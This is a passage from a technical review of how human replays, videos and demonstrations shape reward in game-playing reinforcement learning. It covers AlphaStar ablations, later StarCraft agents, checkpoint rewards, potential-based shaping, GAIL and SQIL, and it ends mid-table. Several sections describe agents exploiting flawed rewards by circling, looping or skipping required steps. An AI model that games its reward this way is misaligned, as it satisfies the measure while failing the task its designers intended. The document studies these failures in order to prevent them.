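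Games against the built-in elite bot give a rough check of these formulas. The bot scored 603, so the main formula predicts that the clone would beat it in 70% of games, and the approximation predicts 80%. The clone actually won 87% before fine-tuning and 96% after it. The formula normally used in chess, which has 10 in place of e, predicts 87%. Under that formula, the gain from z corresponds to a win rate of 69%. One pair of opponents is too little evidence to tell which formula is right, but a range of 59% to 69% is a safer estimate than any single figure.

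In the same simplified setting, the choice of opponents mattered about as much as the KL penalty. The agent reached 1,143 instead of 1,540 when it trained only against a uniform mixture of past versions. Adding both types of exploiter to the league raised the main agent from 1,540 to 1,824, twice the gain from z. But the exploiters started from the human clone, so part of that 284-point gain may depend on replays.

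### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment added z as a single component, which gave the network a plan as an input and pseudo-rewards for following that plan. The gain from z therefore can't be attributed to the pseudo-rewards alone. Separating the two effects would require testing a version that received the plan without the reward.

The gain credited to each method also depends on the order in which they were added. The KL penalty and z both keep human strategies in use, so whichever was added second had less left to improve. If z had been added first, it might have gained more than 140 points and the penalty less than 380. The total of 520 is therefore more reliable than either separate figure.

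The test opponents may also have favoured agents trained with human data. All 57 came from training that used replays. Seventeen had trained to follow strategies that the researchers chose by hand, such as attacking early with air units, and the other 40 were early main agents and exploiters from the full league. An agent that practises human strategies, and meets them when it plays against itself, is likely to be better prepared for such opponents. The test is fair if the aim is to beat people, who use these strategies, but less fair as a measure of how well an agent could play against any opponent.

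This bias is unlikely to explain why the version without human data failed, because that version scored far below even the very easy bot. It could explain more of the 140-point gain from z, since z prepares the agent for this kind of variety.

The experiments were also much narrower than the full project. They used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters except in tests of the exploiters themselves. Training stopped after 10¹⁰ steps. At the full system's rate of about 50,000 steps per second, that would take a little over two days, or about 5% of the 44-day run.

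A longer run might have helped the pretraining-only version catch up, particularly if the human constraints began to limit the other versions. It might equally have made no difference, because an agent that gave up air units too early, as in the air-and-ground example, could need millions of games to return to them. The experiment shows that lasting human guidance helped AlphaStar improve faster early on, but not how large the advantage would have been by the end of a longer run.

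Each rating came from 11,000 games, enough to reduce the error from luck in individual games to roughly 10 points. But repeated games with one trained agent don't measure how much the result would vary if the researchers trained it again. A difference of 84 points is more likely to be due to such variation than one of 380.

This evidence avoids one problem with the Minecraft comparison, in which the penalty replaced the entropy bonus. AlphaStar's loss included both, so the penalty probably did more than encourage exploration.

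### Whether agents actually follow the plan

Three later projects adopted much of AlphaStar's design with far less computing power, each for a different race. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Zerg agent, and *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a Terran agent. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ROA-Star, a Protoss agent.

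All three kept z and rewarded their main agents for matching it. Han and colleagues also kept the 25% activation rate for their main agent.

Wang and colleagues found that their main agent only partly followed the plan it was given, called z. They suspected that it had too little practice with each of the hundreds of plans. Its win rate against a copy playing without a plan ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on the plan. A low win rate could mean that the plan is poor or that the agent carries it out poorly, so Huang and colleagues tracked both the win rate and the edit distance for every plan.

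They also found that agents could exploit the edit-distance reward when a plan was hard to carry out. An agent would build the plan's common military units, which brought it closer to the target, but skip the critical items, as in the stargate example.

For one type of exploiter, Huang and colleagues replaced the edit-distance reward with a stricter one. The agent earned a reward for each correct item only until its first mistake. An extra term in the loss then raised the probability of building the item it had missed. In the earlier example, the agent would earn rewards for the probe, pylon and first gateway. Its second gateway would end the rewards, and the extra loss term would make it more likely to build the assimilator instead.

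The new reward lacks the tolerance for small changes that made edit distance attractive. That is reasonable for an exploiter meant to try an unfamiliar strategy properly, but it would suit a main agent poorly because a main agent needs to adapt its build order to its opponent.

### Giving human plans to the opponents

AlphaStar's exploiters were rewarded only for winning, and later projects found that this made some strategies hard to discover. Wang and colleagues found that such exploiters had great difficulty learning to do the reaper rush well, an early attack with fast infantry that people commonly use. The researchers instead started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a chosen z. These exploiters became much stronger at the rush, and the main agent learned to defend against it, including when people played it.

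Huang and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They trained their own copy of AlphaStar and several variants for five days each on the same hardware, then had the main agents play one another. The table gives each agent's win rate against the opponent it beat least often.

| Version | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar copy | 6% |
| Exploiters follow randomly chosen human plans | 12% |
| Exploiters follow selected human plans | 21% |
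| Opponent prediction added, ordinary exploiters | 19% |
| ROA-Star, with selected plans and opponent prediction | 50% |

Giving exploiters random plans with the original edit-distance reward doubled the worst win rate, but it was still low. Selecting the plans helped more. Some exploiters received plans that the main agent often won with, so that they could refine those plans. Others received plans that the main agent carried out badly, along with the stricter reward. This comparison supports rewarding agents for following human strategies, but the main agent benefited indirectly, through better opponents. The main agent in the AlphaStar copy already received z and its pseudo-rewards.

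Huang and colleagues trained a network on human games to predict what an opponent had built out of sight. They froze the part that summarised the opponent's strategy and gave its output to the agent. They also rewarded the agent every 30 seconds for any improvement in the predictions, which encouraged it to send units to scout. This reward relied on what the network had learned from human games, but the agent didn't have to copy how people scout to earn it.

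Huang and colleagues added it because AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and had lost to Grandmaster players who used a cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. DeepMind's hand-picked test strategies had included a cannon rush, so having human strategies in the project was not enough to make the agent recognise that attack in time. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star won 32 of 60 games against three professional players, who each played 20 games and were free to look for weaknesses.

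### When the human clone is too weak

The KL penalty worked less well in TStarBot-X. AlphaStar's clone played at the level of Diamond, one of the ladder's upper leagues, while TStarBot-X's clone lost some games to players in Platinum, the league below. Han and colleagues suspected that their clone was weaker because they used a smaller network and only Zerg-against-Zerg replays. They thought that keeping the main agent close to such a weak clone prevented it from improving efficiently.

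They therefore added a KL penalty with a moving reference, the agent's saved version from the previous training period, about 12 hours earlier. The penalty applied only in the first four minutes of each game. The agent could still move far from human play if it did so gradually.

Han and colleagues introduced this penalty 42 days into their 57-day main training run, and all the agents then became markedly stronger. The penalty also had a large benefit in separate week-long experiments. These results suggest that AlphaStar's 380-point gain from its penalty depended partly on having a good clone, and that a project with fewer replays or a smaller network might gain less.

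Han and colleagues still used human data to create variety. When they first copied AlphaStar's league, the agents' strategies became too similar within five days. They fine-tuned six clones on replays that featured particular units or strategies, such as attacking with workers, and used them as starting points for exploiters. A stronger KL penalty kept each of these exploiters close to its own clone. They also wrote a few rules by hand, such as building anti-air defences after seeing the opponent's air units. The final agent won 35 of its 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players, although some of these players were using a race they didn't specialise in.

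Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) criticise AlphaStar in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* for using human data in too many ways, which they think makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. Their small-scale version nevertheless kept both the pseudo-rewards and the KL penalty. They report that its final performance was "not ideal", but they had cut down the network and the training to fit an ordinary computer, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the human data.

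SCC is a partial counterexample. It was trained with rewards for following z and a KL penalty for diverging from the policy it had learned by imitating humans. Yet in a match against the professional player TIME, it built large numbers of Vikings, which can fight in the air or on the ground, and used them on the ground. People seldom used this strategy, and according to Wang and colleagues, some players began to adopt it after the match.

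## How can an agent be rewarded for progress along a recorded game?

AlphaStar earned pseudo-rewards for building what a human had built, so its designers needed replay files that listed the buildings. A video of a game has no such list, but it shows the player's route. A designer can place checkpoints along that route and reward the agent for reaching each one. The agent works out its own actions, so this method can use recordings that contain no actions to clone.

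### Checkpoints from YouTube videos

Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, tried this on three Atari games in which points are very rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent needs about 100 steps to reach its first points, so an agent that acts at random almost never scores. For each game, the researchers chose a few YouTube videos of people playing, each 3 to 10 minutes long. The videos differed from the agent's version of the game in size, resolution and colour, and some had text or avatars on the screen.

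Comparing such pictures pixel by pixel works badly, so the researchers trained a network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Pictures of the same moment of the game in two different videos should have similar embeddings. Because nobody had marked which moments matched, the researchers used two training tasks whose answers could be taken from the videos themselves.

In one task, the network received two pictures from the same video and predicted how many frames apart they were, choosing from 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 and 21–200. The player's position helps with this, unlike a caption that never changes. In the other task, the network predicted the time between a picture and a snippet of sound. Atari games make a noise when the player jumps or picks something up, and this task led the network to give more weight to items such as keys. The agent itself never received any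 sound.

To test the embedding, the researchers took a frame from one video, found its nearest match in a second video, and then found that frame's nearest match in the first. The test succeeded if the final match was within one frame of the original. The success rate was 44% with the embedding and 31% with raw pixels. When the path also went through a third video, the rates were 28% and 8%. Most frames failed this strict test, but a checkpoint needs only a rough match.

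The researchers then took one video and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames, or about one per second. The agent's reward at each step was

0.5 if similarity(agent's picture, checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where the similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Only the next two checkpoints after the last one collected could earn a reward. A ten-minute video would have about 560 checkpoints, worth about 280 in total.

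The table compares average scores. DQfD is an earlier agent that learned from demonstrations with recorded actions and rewards.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent without demonstrations | 2,500 | 0 | 4,234 |
| DQfD | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Checkpoint rewards only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
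| Checkpoint rewards and game's reward | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

Adding the game's reward to the checkpoint reward raised the score by 56% in Montezuma's Revenge and 40% in Pitfall!, but by less than 1% in Private Eye. With the game's reward alone, the same learning algorithm scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! and found only the first two rewards in Private Eye. With checkpoints matched by raw pixels instead of the embedding, the agent scored about 17,000 in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two games, so it needed the embedding as well as the checkpoints.

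These scores come from the best policy for each game, so they don't show how much results varied between training runs. The average human is also easier to beat than the players in the videos. All four Private Eye players scored more than 101,000, and two of the four Pitfall! players scored more than 113,000. The agent came close to the Private Eye players but did not beat them. The experiment had no pretraining-only version, because the videos contained no actions for a policy to copy.

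### Circling for bonuses and missing shortcuts

The rule about order stops an agent from standing at one checkpoint and collecting 0.5 on every step, which would earn it more in 600 steps than the whole ten-minute route.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a similar result from a 1998 experiment. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards a goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

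Rewarding checkpoints only in order creates a different problem when the game has a better route than the recorded one. Suppose a shortcut skips ten checkpoints. The agent misses the 5 points for those ten, and because only the next two checkpoints count, it also earns nothing for later checkpoints unless it goes back. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) describes a similar limitation in robotics and animation, where a reward that compares the agent with a recording frame by frame makes it hard for the agent to deviate when the task requires it. Some of the newer methods the paper surveys use only a few key frames, or imitate the recording only while the agent is also doing well at the task.

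Another solution is to use the recorded positions as practice goals. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the agent has reached each position in a demonstration, finds the furthest one it reaches regularly, and chooses a goal at random from the positions around it. The agent tries to reach that goal and then explores further. Its reward depends on the estimated number of steps left to the goal, so it can take any route. As the agent improves, the goals move towards the end of the demonstration.

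### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping, an extra reward that an agent can't accumulate by going in circles. The designer chooses a potential Φ(*s*) for every state *s*, such as how far along the recorded route it lies. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an additional reward of

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

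The discount factor γ is the number by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1, a later reward counts as much as an immediate one.

We can see the effect in a small treasure game with four states. Each move subtracts 1 from the score, and reaching the treasure adds 10 and ends the game. The recorded player went from the start to a bridge, then a tower, then the treasure, overlooking a door that leads straight from the start to the tower. A player can also walk back from the bridge to the start.

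One designer gives the agent a plain bonus of 3 each time it reaches the bridge or the tower. Another uses shaping with γ = 1 and potentials of 2 for the start, 5 for the bridge, 8 for the tower and 0 for the treasure. The table gives the total return for several ways of playing.

| Route | Task reward only | With plain bonus | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the door | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Recorded route | 7 | 13 | 5 |
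| Recorded route after one loop to the bridge and back | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Recorded route after ten loops | −13 | 23 | −15 |

With the plain bonus, the recorded route has a higher return than the door, and looping has a higher return still. Each loop loses 2 for moves and earns 3, so the agent gets the highest return by never fetching the treasure. With shaping, every return drops by exactly 2, so the door remains the best choice.

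The reduction is always 2 because the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum, in which the middle terms cancel. For the recorded route, the sum is

[Φ(bridge) − Φ(start)] + [Φ(tower) − Φ(bridge)] + [Φ(treasure) − Φ(tower)] = Φ(treasure) − Φ(start) = 0 − 2.

Every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its terms cancel. The rewards also cancel in a loop, where the agent gains 3 by walking to the bridge and loses 3 by walking back.

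Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a game of N moves with any discount factor. The shaping rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*_N the last. The agent's choices can't affect Φ(*s*₀). If the potential of the last state is zero, shaping changes the return of every game from the same starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

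### When the guarantee holds

The potential must be zero wherever a game ends. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 points and the other worth 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, the agent prefers the one worth 0 points whenever γ is above about 0.1. The rule also applies when a game ends because the agent dies or reaches a time limit in training. An agent that dies at the tower must lose the tower's 8 points, or it will still be rewarded for getting there and dying.

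Φ must also depend only on the current state, so if it counts the checkpoints the agent has passed, that count has to be part of the state. The shaping formula must use the same γ as the learner. The original proof assumes a finite number of states and actions. When γ = 1, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually ends the game, so the treasure game would need a move limit.

Klassen's version of the proof uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same number, Φ(*s*), so their ranking doesn't change. This is true for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped game is also nearly optimal for the original.

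Grześ also discusses games with several learning agents. In these games, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This again requires the potential to be zero at the end of the game.

Aytar and colleagues' checkpoint reward is not potential-based, because the agent keeps the reward it has collected when the game ends. A designer could make it potential-based by setting Φ to 0.5 times the number of checkpoints passed and subtracting the total at the end. But an agent with no other reward would then have nothing to learn, since every policy would get the same return. The agent could therefore score highly without the game's reward only because the checkpoint rewards changed which policy was best.

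### A potential built from demonstrations

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential from recorded pairs of state and action. An action has a high potential if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. To calculate it, they take all the demonstrated pairs with that action, find the one whose state *s*_d is closest to the agent's state *s*, and set

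Φ(*s*, *a*) = exp( −distance(*s*, *s*_d)² / 2σ ).

Every state variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number σ controls how far the influence of a demonstrated action spreads. With σ = 0.2, an action demonstrated in exactly the agent's state has a potential of 1. The potential falls to 0.90 when the demonstrated state is 0.2 away from the agent's state, and to 0.08 when it is 1 away. If the demonstrator never took the action, its potential is zero.

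This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaping reward becomes γΦ(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*, *a*), where *a*′ is the next action. Brys and colleagues rely on an extension of the original proof that covers this case. They also used Φ as the starting estimate of every Q-value, so that the agent preferred demonstrated actions from its first move.

They tested the method on Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced. The demonstrator was a nearly optimal reinforcement-learning agent that made 5% of its moves at random. With a demonstration of 128 steps, the agent learned much faster than from the task reward alone. It also learned faster than an agent using HAT, an existing method that trains a decision tree on the demonstration and uses it to set the starting Q-values. With the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, HAT did better.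 The decision tree smoothed over the demonstrator's random moves, while Φ rewarded the agent for copying them.

Brys and colleagues used human play in a version of Super Mario Bros. They compared four demonstrators, giving the agent one recorded run each time.

| Demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weak reinforcement-learning agent | 962 |
| Simple hand-written program | 1,250 |
| Human | 1,924 |
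| Nearly optimal reinforcement-learning agent | 2,619 |

The human was the second-best player, but a decision tree that copied the human's moves did worse than trees that copied the other demonstrators, because the human played inconsistently. With every demonstrator, agents that used Φ learned at least as well as those that used HAT or the task reward alone.

But the Mario agents did not receive the shaping reward. Brys and colleagues found that using Φ only to set the starting Q-values worked better, possibly because these agents observed only a small part of the game's state. The Mario result is therefore evidence for the benefit of a better starting point, which is closer to using replays only for pretraining. The Cart Pole agent used Φ for both the starting Q-values and the reward, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either.

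### When a shaping reward is the same as a head start

For some learners, using replays as a reward signal is equivalent to using them only for pretraining. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with its Q-values set to the potential.

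The argument is short for Q-learning, which moves its estimate Q(*s*, *a*) towards the reward *r* plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Let learner A start with all its estimates at zero and receive shaping, and let learner B start at Φ and receive none. At first, A's estimates equal B's minus Φ. When A moves from *s* to *s*′, its error is

*r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max Q_A(*s*′, ·) − Q_A(*s*, *a*).

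Replacing each Q_A with Q_B − Φ makes all the potentials cancel, which leaves

*r* + γ max Q_B(*s*′, ·) − Q_B(*s*, *a*).

This is B's error, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates stay exactly Φ apart. The learners rank the actions within any state in the same order, so they behave identically under most common rules for choosing actions.

Adding this kind of reward throughout training therefore has no advantage over using the same information at the start. The proof assumes that agents trained in these two ways have the same experiences, and the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training. The equivalence is also less useful for neural networks, because it is difficult to set all of a network's starting estimates to chosen values, so a shaping reward may be an easier way to add the information.

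### Slow learning with a perfect potential

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may not find in the time available. In the treasure game, shaping gives the agent a reward of 3 for its first step onto the bridge. If training stops before the agent has tried the door, it will have learned the recorded route, even though the door is still the best choice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that shaping will speed up learning.

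Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a potential that should be ideal. Their agent had to cross a 25 by 25 grid from one corner to the other, with a reward only at the goal. They set the potential, Φ, to each square's true value under the best policy. Every best move then has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other move a negative one, so the agent could in principle recognise a mistake immediately.

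When all the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. It learned quickly when they started at or very near zero. If the Q-values start too high, every action the agent tries looks disappointing, so it has to try them all, possibly several times. If they start too low, a poor action can look good just because the agent tried it first, and the agent may keep repeating it.

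Shaping can also give a small step forward a negative reward. Suppose Φ rises by 0.5 at each checkpoint, γ is 0.99, and each move takes the agent to the next checkpoint. After 100 checkpoints, Φ is 50, and reaching the next one gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005. Standing still would give −0.5, so moving on is still better. But if the Q-values start at zero, then once the agent has tried moving on, that action looks worse than those it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the end states can correct for the starting Q-values. However, this can make all endings look attractive, or all of them look bad, early in training.

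### Learning to recognise progress from video

Recent methods train a network to estimate progress from recordings, so the designer doesn't have to choose checkpoints. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict how much of a video separates two frames, with a negative value if the frames are in reverse order. The agent's reward at each step is the predicted distance between its previous frame and its current one, plus a reward for completing the task. Moving backwards therefore tends to cancel the reward for moving forwards, as with potential-based shaping, though only approximately, because the network predicts each step separately.

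This reward gave the best results in nine of ten simulated robot tasks, with the same learning algorithm for every reward and eight training runs for each. It also did better than the simulator's hand-written reward in nine of the tasks. However, the main videos showed scripted programs rather than people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble with back-and-forth movement. If the same picture appears four steps and one step before the end, a network that takes single frames as input can only predict the average, 2.5. This could matter in games where a player fetches a key and returns through the same room, unless the screen also shows that the player has the key.

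A learned reward can also be wrong in situations that no video covers. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses predicted progress as a potential and trains the network to give low-confidence predictions for situations that only the agent reaches. This should stop the agent from earning large rewards for strange behaviour, but it may also discourage useful strategies that the experts never tried.

The best-controlled comparison in games comes from Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*. They took a model that processes both pictures and text and trained it to put shuffled video frames back in order. They then froze it and used it to reward an agent. Every 15 steps, the model received the agent's latest frames in shuffled order, apart from the first, and tried to sort them by progress. The reward was the Spearman correlation between the model's order and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect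 match and −1 for a complete reversal. For *n* frames, it equals

1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a frame's predicted and true positions. If the model swaps the last two of four frames, the reward is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. An agent that wanders aimlessly produces frames that are hard to sort, so it should earn little.

Maksyuta and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with different rewards on three levels of the Game Boy puzzle game Catrap and the opening level of a Kirby game. The table shows average success rates over five training runs. Rank2Reward is an earlier method that also learns from the order of video frames.

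| Reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the level | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | not tested |
| Frame order, model not trained on videos | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Frame order, model trained on videos | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |

The trained model's reward clearly helped on Catrap levels 2 and 4. The advantage on level 6 is uncertain, because the success rate had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between runs. In Kirby, the agent did much better with a reward for completing the level. Maksyuta and colleagues did not test the two rewards together in these games, so it is unclear whether adding the video reward would have helped.

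This reward is not potential-based, and an agent could exploit it by going in circles. In tests on sequences that moved forwards and then backwards, the total reward kept growing when the model scored windows of only a few frames, even though the sequences made no net progress. Medium-length windows largely avoided this, while very long ones gave almost no reward. The reward may also favour slow play, since every additional window gives the agent another chance to earn up to 1.

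The model could reward progress in a game it had not been trained on. When trained on videos of a simulated robot arm, it led to success rates of 100%, 87% and 53% on the three Catrap levels, averaged over three runs. When trained on videos of people assembling a sofa, it led to 100%, 7% and 20%. The agents probably benefited more from a general measure of progress than from any particular player's route. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the value of human game recordings, but it also suggests that such a reward is less likely to tie an agent to one human route.

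## How can a trained classifier reward play that resembles the replays?

Most of the progress rewards described above come from networks that learn from recordings alone. A designer can also train the network on the agent's own games, so that it learns how the agent's play still differs from people's. Ho and Ermon (2016) turned such a classifier into a reward in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, GAIL, needs no task reward or checkpoints.

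### Rewarding an agent for passing as human

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy.
2. The learner updates the classifier on pairs of situation and action, some from the agent's play and some from the recordings, so that it gives human pairs a high probability of being human and the agent's pairs a low one.
3. The agent receives a reward for each action, which is higher the more probable the classifier makes it that a person acted.
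4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy slightly to earn more of this reward.

Let D(*s*, *a*) be the probability the classifier gives to a human source. The classifier's updates raise the following quantity, and the policy's updates lower it:

average of ln D(*s*, *a*) over human play + average of ln(1 − D(*s*, *a*)) over the agent's play − λH(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy and λ is its weight, which Ho and Ermon set to zero in all but one of their tasks. (In their paper D is the probability that the pair came from the agent. Later papers mostly reverse this, as here.)

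If a pair makes up a share *h* of the human data and a share *g* of the agent's, the best possible classifier gives it D = *h*/(*h* + *g*). Suppose jumping at a certain gap accounts for 3% of the human pairs and 1% of the agent's. D is then 0.75, so the jump earns a high reward and the agent makes it more often. When the jump accounts for 3% of the agent's pairs too, D falls to 0.5. If D is 0.5 for every pair, the agent reaches the same situations as people, equally often, and acts as they do. Ho and Ermon proved that an agent trained against a perfect classifier minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between the two sets of pairs.

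The classifier scores both the game state and the action, whereas cloning and a human anchor evaluate only the choice of action. An agent that has reached states unlike those in the replays can therefore earn more reward by returning to states that resemble them. But an agent trained only to make its play indistinguishable from human play can at best play like the people in the replays, including their mistakes. This is one reason researchers also try to infer rewards from rankings of recorded games.

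Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated physics tasks, with trained agents as the experts. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the task reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, reported that GAIL needed as few as 200 recorded steps but up to 25 million steps of practice. Their version reuses old experience and needed about a tenth as much practice.

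### Why the sign of the reward matters

Researchers have turned D into a reward in several ways. The table gives the reward for three outputs of the classifier.

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank single moves in the same order, but they can rank whole games differently. Under the first, an agent that plays 100 moves at D = 0.5 gets a total reward of 69, while one that stalls for 1,000 less convincing moves at D = 0.1 gets 105. Under the second, the 100-move game totals −69, while an agent that dies on its first move, at D = 0.1, gets −2.3.

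Kostrikov and colleagues show that looping can earn more reward than the direct route even when the classifier is as good as it can be. Their example can be adapted to a shorter version of the treasure game, with the treasure just beyond the bridge. The human walks to the bridge and takes the treasure. The agent walks to the bridge, back to the start, to the bridge again and then to the treasure. Walking to the bridge makes up half of each player's moves, so D is 0.5. Taking the treasure makes up half of the human's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The human never walked back, so D for that move is 0. With −ln(1 − D) as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44.

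This bias can make a classifier look better than it is. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) compared GAIL with and without it. In the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, where a good player stays alive as long as possible, GAIL did better with the always-positive reward. In Lunar Lander, where the game ends when the craft lands, the always-negative reward helped. The agent succeeded in 98% of attempts with it and 67% with the unbiased reward when starting from positions that were not in the recordings. Kostrikov and colleagues found that an always-negative reward can sometimes produce good results without any expert recordings.

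The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end the game quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues have the classifier assess the end of the game as well. They treat a finished game as a special state that continues forever, and the agent keeps collecting whatever reward the classifier gives that state. An agent that dies where people survive then gets a low reward for dying, rather than an automatic zero.

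### Judging movements instead of actions

A classifier, like a checkpoint reward, can work without recorded actions. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trained animated characters from clips of human movement, which show how a body moved but not the forces that moved it. Its classifier, called an adversarial motion prior, takes two consecutive states as input.

The classifier learns to output a score *d* of 1 for human movement and −1 for the character's. The character's total reward at each step is

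0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × max[0, 1 − 0.25(*d* − 1)²].

The second term equals 1 when *d* is 1, 0.75 when *d* is 0, and 0 when *d* is −1 or lower. The task reward might be given for moving in a given direction at a given speed. The designer therefore uses the task reward to set what the character should do, while the recordings influence how it moves.

The two rewards together produced behaviour that no clip contained. After training on separate clips of walking and punching, a character learned to walk up to a target and punch it. But the clips also limited what the character could learn. Peng and colleagues set target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second and scored how well the character matched them, from 0 to 1. It scored 0.90 with clips of walking, jogging and running, and 0.63 with only running clips. With only walking clips it scored 0.46, because it never ran.

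Peng and colleagues also tried using the clips only for pretraining. They trained a controller to imitate the clips, then used the task reward alone to train a second network that gave the controller instructions. This system learned new tasks faster, although its pretraining had taken 300 million steps. Its final task performance was similar to that of characters trained with the classifier reward and characters trained without clips. Keeping the classifier reward during task training mainly made the movement look more natural. The pretrained system moved less naturally because the second network could give the controller instructions unlike any it had received before.

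### Fixed rewards instead of a classifier

Reddy and colleagues' own method, SQIL, replaces the classifier with two constant rewards. Recorded moves go into the agent's replay buffer with a reward of 1 each, and the agent's own moves go in with a reward of 0. The agent trains with a form of Q-learning on batches that contain equal numbers of both.

Like cloning, Q-learning favours recorded moves, but it also passes their value back to earlier situations. Suppose the agent has left the recorded route, and one move leads back to a situation worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, that move is worth 9.9, even though its immediate reward is 0. A move that leads further away is worth less, so the agent learns to return.

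As the agent improves, more of its moves match the recordings, but it still receives 0 for them. If half of the examples of a move come from people and half from the agent, the move's average reward is 0.5. Training on equal batches of human and agent examples keeps the average from falling further. Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the learner's error has levelled off.

In a car-racing game, the car started either facing along the track, as in the recordings, or at a right angle to it. The table shows average scores.

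| Method | Car along the track | Car across the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −68 | −21 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| Cloning | 698 | −45 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

The agent trained by behavioural cloning usually drove straight into the grass, while the SQIL agent learned to turn back onto the track, a manoeuvre missing from the recordings. SQIL also beat cloning and the unbiased version of GAIL in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

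When Reddy and colleagues removed the agent's own moves from SQIL's training in Lunar Lander, success from unfamiliar starting positions fell from 89% to 12%, so the method depends on practice as well as recordings. SQIL also needs recordings that include the player's actions, and the recordings in all these tests came from trained agents. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tested only on artificial demonstrations may perform badly with human data.

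### Making Mario agents press the buttons people press

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) used recordings of people playing Super Mario Bros. They added the human data last, after the agents had learned to play from rewards based on game events.

They first trained three kinds of agent with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Every agent earned 1 point for each new 16-tile stretch of a level and 5 for winning. The "runner" earned nothing else. The "killer" earned an extra 2.5 for each enemy killed, up to a limit in each stretch, and the "collector" earned an extra 2.5 for each coin or power-up. The table shows how many of 1,000 unfamiliar levels each agent completed at least once in ten attempts, with one life per attempt.

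| Levels used in training | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
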